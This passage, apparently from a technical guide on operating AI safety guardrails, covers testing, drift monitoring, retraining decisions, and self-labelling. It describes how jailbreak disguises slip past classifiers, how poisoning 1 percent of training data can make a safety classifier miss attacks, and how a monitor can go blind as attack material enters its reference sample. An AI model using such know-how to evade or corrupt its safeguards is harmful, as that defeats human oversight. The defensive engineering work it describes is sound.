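When adding the phishing group to its fixed test set, the operator should include new wordings of the disguise, since a guardrail could learn to block only the original 40 messages. It should also include real requests for training material. Otherwise, a guardrail that blocked every message containing the word "training" would pass.

The test itself can be faulty. Wu once found 67 checks that had run on empty text for months without anyone noticing. To guard against this, Wu switches off each detection rule in turn and confirms that the failure it was written to catch gets through again. A guardrail operator could similarly run a new test on the version of the guardrail that had the fault. If that version passes, the test does not detect the fault.

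Tests can also confirm that a repair was made without checking whether it solved the problem. Wu's system wrote a nightly summary of an archive. A person noticed that nearly all of the summary's citations came from a single month, because the program was reading only one end of the archive. The first repair moved the problem to the other end, but it passed all 22 of its tests because none of them checked which months a reader would see. For a guardrail, this means testing whether the user still receives the harmful reply, as well as whether the new rule has loaded.

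### Checks that only find what people found before

Wu's October 2026 study also shows that a collection of such tests may do little against new failures. It concerns an agent system that writes reports and digests, not a guardrail, and the failures are mostly technical faults and made-up content. Wu's earlier study of 22 incidents in the same system found that people reading the output had discovered about 70 percent of silent failures. At the time, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, which reported no problem during most of the incidents.

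Wu then tried to automate part of what those people did. The new daily check applies five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. For example, one rule looks for error codes in text meant for users, because the system had once turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". When a rule finds something, a language model reads the report and gives a verdict.

In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four good reports. They caught none of the four held-out examples, which were made-up statements of kinds that no rule covered. One was an invented conference acceptance, which contains no error code or telltale phrase and looks exactly like a true one. The language model was not part of these tests and might have caught some of the held-out examples, but it reads a report only after a rule has found something.

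The live results were inconclusive. The check raised no alarms during 12 days of full operation, so Wu reports its precision as undefined rather than counting the lack of alarms as a success. It also raised none in the next 56 daily runs, up to early October. But on 18 August, a person reading a routine report noticed two false labels about source reliability, which none of the check's five rules could detect. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

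Ten examples are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Wu and an AI assistant built the system, the check and the labels. Still, it makes sense that rules written for old failures miss new ones. Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 had left no trace in any text a user would read, so no check of that text could have found them. A guardrail operator should expect a similar division of work. Automated tests can recheck known failures every day with little effort, which leaves people more time to read unfamiliar traffic and user reports, where new kinds of failure are more likely to turn up.

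### Searching for groups where the guardrail is weak

Some repeated failures are hard to recognise from individual errors. If recall is 90 percent in English and 60 percent in Tagalog, each missed Tagalog message may look like an ordinary mistake. The operator can see the pattern only by comparing the number of misses with the number of harmful messages in each language.

Pal and colleagues tested several versions of Uber's guardrail on a benchmark of 2,180 messages, most of them generated by a language model or from templates. A version with only a general description of the agent caught 75 percent of the messages it should have blocked. It caught 92.6 percent of the attacks but only 57.3 percent of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. Giving it a list of allowed requests raised its catch rate for those outside requests to 83.3 percent. Pal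 and colleagues then read the remaining errors and reworded the list, which raised the rate to 93.5 percent with almost no change in false blocks.

The operator can make this comparison for every attribute it records, such as language, country, customer and message length. With many groups, however, some will look weak by chance. If the guardrail's true recall is 90 percent in each of 100 groups and the operator labels 20 harmful messages per group, about four groups will have a measured recall of 75 percent or lower. The operator should therefore label new messages from the weak groups before trying to repair anything. A group that scored this low only by chance has about a 4 percent probability of doing so again on 20 new harmful messages.

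This works only for attributes that someone thought to record. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to find other groups. A language model first reads the texts and names their topics without seeing the classifier's categories. A program then counts how many texts fall under each combination of category and topic. If one category is spread over several unrelated topics, its definition is probably too vague, and if two categories share a topic, their definitions may overlap. The paper comes mostly from Google's trust and safety teams, but its table only illustrates the method and is not evidence of how well it works.

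An operator could apply the same idea to a guardrail's verdicts. Suppose the model finds a topic nobody would have thought to check, "recovering lost cryptocurrency", and the guardrail blocked 130 of its 300 messages. The verdicts could all be right if the messages come from both victims and scammers, or the guardrail may be treating similar messages differently. Labelling 50 of the messages would probably show which.

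### Finding patterns without reading conversations

All these methods work better when people can read users' messages, but many of those messages are private. Uber keeps raw prompts and replies out of its routine statistics. When it keeps text for debugging, it takes only a sample, removes or redacts what it does not need, restricts access, and deletes the text after a set time.

Another approach is to have a language model summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details. A program groups the summaries, and reviewers see only a description of each group and its size. To protect individuals further, the program can hide any group with fewer than, say, 50 accounts. At the hypothetical service, reviewers would still learn about the phishing disguise, which 160 accounts used, but not the romance scams, which all came from one account. Flags from a system like self-assessment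 can cover such cases, since many serious flags on one account are a reason to look at that account.

Summaries also leave out details that reviewers may need. From the summary "The user asked for a phishing email for a training course", reviewers can count similar requests, but they can't tell which words lowered the guardrail's score. The team could use summaries to find and count groups of similar failures, then ask for permission to read a few of the original messages from the groups it decides to fix.

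Some business customers do not let the AI company keep their data. Standard safeguards for these customers check each request separately, so they can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Anthropic released a public test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for this problem, on 24 November 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. An automated system looks for patterns across requests and sends alerts to the customer's security team. The alerts contain no prompts or replies, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

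This leaves the customer's security team to open the conversations behind an alert and decide whether an employee was misusing Claude, an agent had gone beyond its instructions, or the alert was false. Anthropic can't check by hand whether its classifiers were right, and it does not use the data to train them. The people who maintain the classifiers might therefore not learn of a new jailbreak that appears only in these conversations unless a customer chooses to send them an example.

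Security professionals who want Anthropic to block less of their cybersecurity work normally have to let it keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention don't have to do this. Customers on Amazon's Bedrock service need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to get the reduced blocking. Asking to keep data seems reasonable, since a customer with weaker automatic blocking can do more harm before anyone notices, and noticing it depends on having a record of past conversations.

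## Deciding when an alarm should lead to retraining

An operator who finds a drop in recall, or a group of similar misses, still has to choose a repair. Retraining is usually the slowest option, and a retrained guardrail can make new mistakes. Existing monitoring systems give little help with this choice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does most of the detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, only nine had tested it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

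### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can make the others unnecessary:

1. Rule out a software fault, using the quick checks on coverage, message length, invalid replies and the fixed test set.
2. Label a sample of the traffic behind the alarm, including messages the guardrail passed.
3. Work out whether recall or the false-positive rate has changed, and for which languages, customers or types of harm.
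4. Choose the smallest remedy that deals with the cause.

Suppose recall has fallen because the software has started truncating long messages. A team that skipped the first step might retrain the guardrail on the truncated messages, but the guardrail can't learn to recognise harmful passages that it never receives.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies a similar sequence to models making predictions on streaming data. It retrains only if a detector has found a change, at least 70 percent of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If there are too few labels or the drop in accuracy is too small, the program alerts a person and keeps the current model running. After it withdraws a new model because of corrupted inputs, it blocks further retraining until the inputs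 look normal or a time limit runs out.

These precautions did not always help. In one test, Sadeghian and colleagues subtly corrupted the inputs of a model that predicts flight delays. Their program was right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a simpler one that retrained at every alarm. They attribute similar losses in a related test partly to their program's smaller training samples. A flight-delay model may be able to adapt to a changed unit of measurement, but a guardrail can't adapt to missing text. The case for checking the software first is therefore stronger for guardrails than this experiment suggests, and the check takes only minutes.

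### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the checks show | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored messages or invalid replies | Software fault | Fix the software |
| New kinds of messages, usual error rates | Harmless drift | None |
| More harmful messages, usual error rates | More people attempting harm | Act on the accounts |
| Same ROC-AUC, different recall at the threshold | An upgrade that moved the scores | New threshold |
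| Misses that share one disguise | A jailbreak that is spreading | Narrow rule |
| Reviewers who disagree about the same messages | Unclear policy | Clearer policy |
| Errors that began with a new version | Faulty release | Rollback to the old version |
| Many kinds of error in a new dialect or type of harm | Gaps in the training data | Retraining |

A narrow rule blocks one known pattern, or holds matching messages for review, and the team can often add it the same day. In the invented week with the phishing disguise, the team could have turned its search into a rule that blocked about 280 harmful messages and about 15 harmless ones. But people will soon change the wording, and a guardrail with hundreds of old rules becomes hard to understand. Each rule should have an expiry date, and the next version of the guardrail should be trained to catch the pattern by then.

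Rollback helps only if the old version still works on today's traffic. It would undo a bad training run but not help with a disguise that the old version also misses. It may also be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

Retraining can also come too late. If it takes ten days and a jailbreak is popular for one week, the new guardrail is deployed after most of the harm. Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that their program would do badly when the data changed again before it could finish labelling, retraining and testing. It did worse than retraining at every alarm on three of the four data streams where changes came too fast, and about the same on the fourth. It did better on two of the three streams with enough time. Seven streams are too few to confirm the prediction, but teams can easily compare in advance how long a problem lasts with how long a repair takes.

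### A schedule, an alarm or a measured loss

Many teams avoid this decision by retraining on a schedule. The alternatives are to retrain when a statistical monitor raises an alarm, or when labels show that the error rate is too high. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared all three on simulated streams of 10,000 items. Halfway through each stream, the rule that determined the correct labels changed. Each method could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times in total. These were the average accuracies after the change:

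| How the rule changed | Schedule | Error rate too high | Statistical alarm | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradually | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best when the change was sudden or gradual. Retraining whenever the error rate was high used up most of its retraining allowance before the change, in response to random variation. The statistical alarm often failed to detect gradual change and left most of its allowance unused. When the rule kept switching back and forth, the schedule performed worst of the three, but the difference between it and the best method could have been due to chance.

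The experiment's design favored scheduled retraining. The change always came halfway through, so the schedule always had about half its retraining runs left. A real operator who had spent the year's budget on false alarms could probably find money for one more run in an emergency. Dasari's models were also simple linear ones that received the correct label for every item immediately. When they also updated after each item, the choice of retraining method made no practical difference, but a guardrail can't learn this way because nobody labels all its traffic.

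One of Dasari's side results is more relevant to guardrails. A dataset of card payments, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent, was unsuitable for the main experiment. The statistical alarm used its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Nearly half of the recorded features changed over time, but the model did not become consistently less accurate. Harmful messages are even rarer at the hypothetical service, so retraining at every alarm could waste a lot of money there.

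Other studies are more favourable to alarms. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict disk and computing-job failures. When the detector was reliable, retraining only after it found a change used as much as 40 percent less energy than retraining on a schedule. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining after detected drift gave roughly the same accuracy as retraining at every interval. An operator with a good detector can therefore skip some scheduled runs without losing much accuracy.

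Xin and colleagues' system updates its toxicity classifier as soon as any one of seven measurements crosses its limit. The updates raised recall from 84.5 to 87.8 percent on later comments from the same collection, and from 71.1 to 85.2 percent on a separate hate-speech dataset. These results show that the updates helped, but the same updates on a fixed schedule could have produced the same gains. Any of the seven limits can also trigger unnecessary retraining, and one of the measurements, the share of missed toxic comments, used true labels that a live service wouldn't have in time.

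Labels can also help operators choose between a minor repair and retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses labels from a small random sample of recent items to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit is within the operator's tolerance, the system keeps running and can make minor corrections, such as recalibrating the scores. If the limit is too high, the system stops relying on the model's own predictions, passes cases to a fallback such as a human reviewer, and prepares a rollback or retraining. In tests on two image collections and a simulated stream, it almost never kept running while the error rate was above the tolerance.

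This would take far more labels for a guardrail's misses. Suppose the hypothetical service tolerates misses in up to 0.05 percent of passed messages, or about 500 a day. Even if reviewers found no misses, they would have to label about 6,000 random passed messages to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.05 percent. On a normal day they would probably find one or two misses in that sample and need even more labels. A system that switched to its fallback whenever it lacked this proof would be using the fallback much of the time. Like PPRM, the method is better suited to blocked messages.

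A sensible approach for a guardrail is to retrain on a regular schedule, use alarms to trigger audits, and retrain early only if an audit finds a serious loss of performance. Dasari suggests studying a similar mix of scheduled and triggered retraining but does not test one. The schedule must leave enough time for each run to finish. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, so the system skipped every other run.

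### Weighing the costs

An early retraining run is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs before the next planned update:

value of retraining = days of benefit × (misses avoided a day × harm per miss + false blocks avoided a day × harm per false block)

cost of retraining = labelling + training and testing + expected harm from new errors

The days of benefit start when the new guardrail goes live, not when the team decides to build it.

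Suppose the hypothetical service's recall falls from 90 to 70 percent, which adds 400 misses a day, and retraining would prevent 300 of them. The next planned update is 30 days away and retraining now would take 10 days, so its benefit would last 20 days. If the operator values the harm of an average miss at $10, retraining early is worth 20 × 300 × $10, or $60,000.

To retrain the guardrail, the team would need to label another 10,000 messages, which takes 83 hours and costs about $3,300 at $40 an hour. Training and testing cost another $15,000. The team also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the new guardrail will raise the false-positive rate from 0.5 to 0.7 percent for five days before anyone corrects it. That would add about 10,000 false blocks at $1 each, for an expected cost of about $2,000. The total cost is about $20,300, so the team should retrain.

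Different circumstances can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Misses avoided a day | Harm per miss | Days of benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall falls to 70 percent | 300 | $10 | 20 | $60,000 |
| Next planned update is in 14 days | 300 | $10 | 4 | $12,000 |
| A narrow rule already stops 200 of these misses | 100 | $10 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Recall falls only in Singlish | 9 | $10 | 20 | $1,800 |
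| Recall falls only in Singlish, on self-harm | 9 | $200 | 20 | $36,000 |

With a planned update two weeks away, the team should wait and use a narrow rule in the meantime. Once the rule is in place, retraining early has a net benefit of about zero, because it helps only with the misses that the rule doesn't stop. The last two rows have the same number of misses, and the decision depends entirely on how harmful they are.

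Nobody knows how much harm a miss does in dollars, but the operator can calculate how much it would have to do to justify retraining. In the first row, retraining would prevent 6,000 misses for $20,300, so it is worthwhile if the average miss does more than about $3.40 of harm. People who could never agree on an exact figure may easily agree that it is higher than that. For the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, a fixed limit on misses makes more sense than a dollar value.

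The same prices can help evaluate other remedies. If a lower threshold would catch 60 more harmful messages a day but block 1,500 more harmless ones, it would prevent $600 of harm a day but cause $1,500 of harm.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) studied a more formal version of this problem in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of future retrained ones, adds up the cost of errors and retraining under each choice, and retrains if doing so looks likely to have a lower total cost after allowing for uncertainty. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, although some of the margins were tiny. It still worked reasonably well when they gave it a somewhat wrong ratio of retraining cost to error cost.

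Their results also show why an alarm alone isn't enough to decide whether to retrain. On electricity price data, someone with perfect knowledge of the future would never have retrained when retraining was expensive, and would have retrained 5.6 times on average when it was cheap. A common drift detector led to one retraining run on average in both cases, because its alarms don't depend on cost.

Sadeghian and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. The best policy depended on how many wrong predictions one retraining was counted as equal to. Frequent retraining was best when that number was no more than a few, and never retraining was best when it was very high. Their more cautious program beat all three alternatives (retraining on a schedule, at every alarm or never) on only 4 of 13 streams, and only when the number was in between. On one of those streams, it won when the number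 was between 237 and 961. It retrained about twice per test run before that stream's main change, compared with 17 times for retraining at every alarm, but it was slightly less accurate overall.

A cost rule can fail if it counts too few days of benefit. Sadeghian and colleagues also tested a program that retrained only if the accuracy lost, multiplied by the number of predictions expected before the next alarm, outweighed the cost of retraining. At the highest retraining cost, the program almost stopped retraining on one stream, and its accuracy there fell to 42.5 percent. Each delay looked reasonable by itself, but the losses added up. An operator who keeps postponing retraining, or whose next planned update keeps slipping, should therefore redo the calculation, counting several months of benefit.

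### Repairing verdicts without retraining the guardrail

Sandoval and Topcu offer a repair that takes fewer resources and leaves the guardrail unchanged. They add two small models, called probes, that estimate whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is wrong under the operator's policy. A probe uses the guardrail's internal state, several thousand numbers that the guardrail computes just before giving its verdict. If the probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

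One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones. Suppose a single probe handled both and gave 100 messages the same raw score. Of these messages, 90 have "safe" verdicts, 9 of which are wrong. The other 10 have "unsafe" verdicts, 6 of which are wrong. After calibration, the single probe would give every message a 15 percent chance of error, so the system would reverse none of the verdicts, even though most of the "unsafe" ones are wrong. Separate probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 of Sandoval and Topcu's comparisons. Nearly all of the gain came from letting the two probes rely on different parts of the internal state, and calibrating them separately added almost nothing.

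The probes made three guardrails more accurate on both test datasets, but sometimes increased false blocks. With Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, they caught 35 percent of the misses and reduced the false-positive rate from 4.1 to 2.6 percent. On the other, they caught 70 percent of the misses but raised the false-positive rate from 4.9 to 8.0 percent. That increase would mean about 31,000 more false blocks a day at the hypothetical service. These datasets contain far more harmful material than normal traffic does, so an operator would have to calibrate the probes on its own messages first.

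The probes also drive a maintenance loop:

1. For each kind of verdict, the system counts how often the estimated chance of being correct falls below 50 percent and below 95 percent. A CUSUM monitor on each of these four counts raises an alarm if it stays unusually high.
2. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new messages from the current mix of traffic and refits the probes, using some of the labels for training and the rest for calibration.
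3. The operator tests the refitted probes on another 300 labelled messages. They pass if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above.
4. If they fail, the operator labels another 300 messages and tries again, up to four times in total.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes the guardrail itself.

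Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on recorded traffic to Llama Guard 3. In each of 100 simulated campaigns, they gradually added messages from one type of harm that the probes had not been trained on, until these made up 30 percent of traffic. The monitor detected all 100 campaigns. In the median campaign, the new messages made up 11.5 percent of traffic when the alarm was raised, about 7,300 messages after the campaign began. At the hypothetical service, 11.5 percent is 115,000 messages a day, more than 50 times its normal harmful traffic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the monitor would detect a jailbreak that adds a few hundred misses a day.

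The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no campaign. Each run was about 19,000 messages long, which the hypothetical service handles in 27 minutes. At that rate, the service would have about eight false alarms a day, and each would use at least 600 labels. The operator could raise the alarm level, but real campaigns would then take longer to detect.

The plain KS monitor that detected the same 100 campaigns did so at a median of 13.4 percent of traffic, and it raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The probe-based monitor may have a small lead only because it raises alarms more easily. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that any alarm can start their audit, so an operator who wants only the alarm has little reason to build the probes.

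### What the repairs achieved

In a separate experiment with 100 episodes of simulated drift, refitted probes passed the acceptance test in 79, including 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for the test, compared with 10,000 in the cost example. But passing the test did not always mean the probe had improved. Recall on the test messages rose in 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points.

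Many of these episodes may not have needed a repair. In the episodes that later passed, the old probes had a median recall of 79.2 percent before refitting. Sandoval and Topcu give the exact required recall for only one episode, where it was about 76 percent. If that is typical, the old probes would have met the requirement in more than half of the 79 episodes. Testing them first would have shown this, so the audit should measure how much performance has dropped before anyone chooses a remedy.

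The acceptance test is also too small to separate good repairs from bad ones reliably. In that episode's later tests, only 47 of the 300 messages were harmful, so each harmful message changed measured recall by about 2 points. If the minimum recall is 76 percent, a probe with a true recall of 79 percent would fail such a test more than a quarter of the time, and a probe with a true recall of 72 percent would pass about 30 percent of the time.

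This affected the only episode in which Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning. Refitted probes had failed there even with all 3,720 available labels. Fine-tuning raised the guardrail's recall by about 6 points but pushed false blocks above the limit in four of five training runs. Adding refitted probes solved that problem, and the combination passed all five times on a larger test set of 2,820 messages. On that set, however, the original guardrail also passed with refitted probes and, narrowly, without them. Results from the small test had led the operator to choose the most expensive remedy when no repair was needed.

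Each fine-tuning run took only about six minutes on one graphics processor, so avoiding retraining saves little computing time for a guardrail of this size. The larger benefits are less testing and a lower risk of new false blocks, and an operator who uses the cost rule should put most of its effort into estimating those.

Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each campaign to the reference sample after a successful repair. Two sequences ended when a new campaign raised no alarm, and in one of them attack material already made up more than half of the reference sample. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the guardrail was handling the new campaign well. A scheduled audit would have produced the labels needed to check.

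Operators who buy a guardrail as a service usually can't use this method, because they don't have access to the guardrail's internal state. Sandoval and Topcu also tried probes that used only the guardrail's score. On the dataset where the full probes caught 35 percent of Llama Guard 3's misses, the score-only probes caught 10 percent, because many misses had scores that indicated high confidence that the content was safe.

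An operator who can use the method should first tighten the acceptance test. As written, the test allows a 5-point rise in the false-positive rate, which would add about 50,000 false blocks a day at the hypothetical service. A limit of 0.1 points (about 1,000 more false blocks a day) would be more reasonable. Checking that limit would take tens of thousands of harmless messages, but most would not need individual labels because nearly all the traffic the classifier passes is harmless. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same day's messages and label only a sample of those that only the new version would block.

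## Retraining on production data without making the guardrail worse

When an audit shows that the guardrail needs retraining, live traffic is the obvious source of new examples. It contains dialects, topics and ways of disguising requests that the old training data lacked. But it is unlabeled, and some of the people who write it want the guardrail to fail.

### Where the labels come from

Human audits usually give the best labels, though an agreement check can make those labels look more reliable than they are. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that relies on a library of labelled cases. Initially, a batch of human labels enters the library only if agreement exceeds 95 percent. Where harmful messages are rare, Cohen's kappa would be a better check because it corrects for agreement expected by chance.

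Judge models are cheaper, but a guardrail trained on their labels also learns their mistakes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a Claude Haiku model flagged 19 percent of the news comments that had a harmless reference label. More specific instructions may help. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that has retrained itself largely automatically since April 2026. According to the paper, a judge with a generic prompt tends either to flag both a betting guide and a warning against gambling or to pass both. The Sangfor judge instead gets a written description of what to flag and what to allow for each new threat.

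User reports skew toward false blocks. With the invented reporting rates from earlier, the hypothetical service gets about 225 times as many reports of false blocks as of misses. If the team trains on reports alone, nearly every new example will be a harmless message, and the guardrail will learn to block less. Some reporters are also unreliable. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) demonstrates a document classifier that improves by learning whose feedback to ignore. *LiSA* (2026) argues that retraining is a poor fit when failures are rare and feedback consists of occasional reports. It instead keeps the guardrail fixed and organises the reports into reusable guidance.

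Errors in recent verdicts may not be discovered until later. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) covers about 207,000 post labels that the social network Bluesky reversed. The median time from the post to the reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels and more than six weeks for spam labels. A team that trained on month-old spam labels would therefore include most of the mistakes that Bluesky would eventually correct.

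Labelling only blocked messages also limits retraining, because the next version can learn from corrected false blocks but never gets an example of a miss. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) analyses systems like this, which learn the true label only for items they gave one particular verdict. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

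### Training on the guardrail's own verdicts

People can't label all of a week's traffic, so some systems let the classifier label its own training data. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They first trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

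The researchers then tried self-labelling. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and they retrained it as if every label were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the self-trained detector caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8 percent for the fixed one. Retraining on true labels every week also gave 99.7 percent, so human labels would not have improved the detection rate in this test.

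Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. A detector that can handle last week's wording will usually label a slight variation correctly, and it then learns from that variation before the next one appears. The method depends on a good start and frequent retraining. This is the recall they measured at a 1 percent false-positive rate:

| Labels after the starting period | One month of starting labels, weekly retraining | One week of starting labels, weekly retraining | One week of starting labels, monthly retraining |
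|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| The detector's own | 99.8% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| True labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only one week of starting labels, self-labelling did slightly worse than not retraining the detector. This small loss may be chance, because the researchers ran the one-week comparisons only once, and weekly self-labelling beat no retraining at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.3 percent. The gap between self-labels and true labels appeared at both settings.

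Self-labelling also did little against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested two types of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the self-trained detector caught 10 percent of one type and 14 percent of the other. A separate monitor, which looked for harmful replies rather than familiar wording, caught 51 and 79 percent, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers suggest using this monitor to flag possible new threats for analysts, because its labels may not be reliable enough for automatic retraining.

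The dataset suited self-labelling. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 distinct texts combined with different harmful requests, so many of the jailbreaks in a given week had probably appeared in earlier training data. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The dataset had about one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts. With that mix and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, more than 99 percent of the prompts the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks.

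At the hypothetical service, only 1,800 of the day's 6,790 "unsafe" labels would be correct. The "safe" labels would be 99.98 percent correct, but the errors among them are the misses that retraining is supposed to fix. If a new jailbreak adds 400 misses a day, a week of self-labelling would add 2,800 examples of it to the training data, all labelled "safe", and retraining on them would teach the guardrail to allow it. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker. A safer approach would be to use self-labels only for a sample of plainly harmless traffic, and to have people label the blocked messages and the failures found in audits.

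### Choosing what to train on

DriftGuard, Xin and colleagues' system for comment moderation, chooses the training examples as well as the time of each update. On the 2017 comments, the seven measurements that can trigger an update came out like this:

| Measurement | Change from the reference sample | Needs human labels | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | 0.078 (limit 0.30) | No | No |
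| Share of identity attacks | +3.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| Average identity-attack rating | +0.031 | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.007 | No | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | No | No |
| Share flagged as toxic | −0.1 points | No | No |
| Share of toxic comments missed, out of all comments | +1.2 points | Yes | Yes |

Every alarm came from a measurement that used human labels on the new comments, and none came from the four measurements that a live operator could calculate without labels. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could replace the true labels in the miss monitor with delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they did not test either substitute.

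After an alarm, DriftGuard picks 800 recent comments for training. The target mix is 280 toxic comments with low toxicity scores, 200 toxic comments about identity that the classifier is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments with high scores, and 120 comments whose classification is least certain. Most of these choices require labels, because only a label shows that a low-scoring comment is toxic.

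The researchers compared this mix with 800 random recent comments, half of them toxic. On the 2017 comments, recall was 87.8 percent after training on the chosen mix and 85.0 percent after training on the random comments. But the classifier trained on the random comments missed fewer toxic comments as a share of all comments, 5.0 percent against 6.1 percent. These results can't both hold on the same test set. Dividing the share missed by one minus recall gives the share of comments that are toxic, which should be the same for every classifier tested on that set. It is 50 percent for the chosen mix and for the classifier without an update, but 33 percent for the random comments. On the hate-speech dataset, the same calculation gives 55 percent for the first two and 43 percent for the random comments.

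The published results don't show that DriftGuard's way of choosing examples beats a random choice. Either the random update was tested on a different set or one of its figures is wrong. If its recall is right, it missed 7.5 percent of the 2017 comments and DriftGuard's chosen mix was better. If its share of misses is right, its recall was about 90 percent and the random update was better.

The gain over no update may also come partly from the new threshold. After each update, the researchers set a new threshold on recent comments, aiming for 85 percent recall, while the classifier without an update kept a threshold set on old data. On the hate-speech dataset, recall rose from 71 percent to almost exactly the 85 percent target, but the reported accuracy implies that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 63 to 71 percent. Lowering the threshold without retraining might have produced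 much of this change. On the 2017 comments, recall rose by three points while the false-positive rate stayed at about 21 percent, so the update probably did improve the classifier there.

Retraining a guardrail only on difficult cases can give worse results than including cases it already handles. Ming and colleagues tested this on requests to help people gamble, a type of harm their guardrail had often missed. Training on the difficult examples alone gave a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 8.8 percent. Adding some easy examples, especially of the kind the old version already handled well, raised recall to 99 percent and lowered the false-positive rate to 1.5 percent. When Piet and colleagues retrained on only the most uncertain half of each week's self-labelled prompts, recall fell from 99.8 to 97.8 percent, slightly below the level with no retraining.

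The method used to select retraining examples limits what the guardrail can learn. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that updates itself only when a detector finds a prompt unlike its training data. The detector caught 95.5 percent of jailbreaks with unusual wording. But when Ming and colleagues tested the system on two types of misinformation written in ordinary language, the detector flagged neither, so the guardrail never learned to block them. A random audit takes more work, but it gives every kind of miss some chance of entering the training set.

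### Poisoned training data

People who know that a guardrail learns from live traffic can write messages to influence it. *WAPP* (2026), a study of web application firewalls, describes how the training population becomes "part of the attack surface". In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting 1 percent of the training data could make a safety classifier block up to 100 percent of a chosen kind of harmless message, or miss up to 96 percent of attacks.

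A test of overall accuracy can miss damage this narrow. Suppose 10 of the 20,000 harmless messages in the hypothetical service's test set are about one area of law, and the new version blocks all of them. That raises the overall false-positive rate by only 0.05 percentage points, which is within the 0.1-point limit suggested earlier. The operator should also check false blocks by subject, format and company name, and look into any group where they rise sharply.

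To help keep suspicious material out of the training set, the operator can record where every example came from, limit how many come from one account or group of related accounts, and hold back examples from new accounts. If a bad example does get in, the record lets the team find everything else from the same source. At Sangfor, a person must confirm each new threat before retraining starts, which takes about two hours of work per threat. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the system hard to poison.

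### Keeping older abilities

A guardrail trained only on the newest failures can get worse at the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that the usual remedies, such as changing only some of the model's weights, often work but have no formal guarantee.

Sangfor trains each version from the original base model, using all the data kept so far. The guardrail's F1-score on the first new threat barely changed over six rounds, going from 96.7 out of 100 after the first to 96.2 after the last. However, its score on one of six public benchmarks fell four points in the fourth round and recovered most of that in the fifth. The training set grows with every round, although Sangfor keeps only 50 to 70 percent of each new batch.

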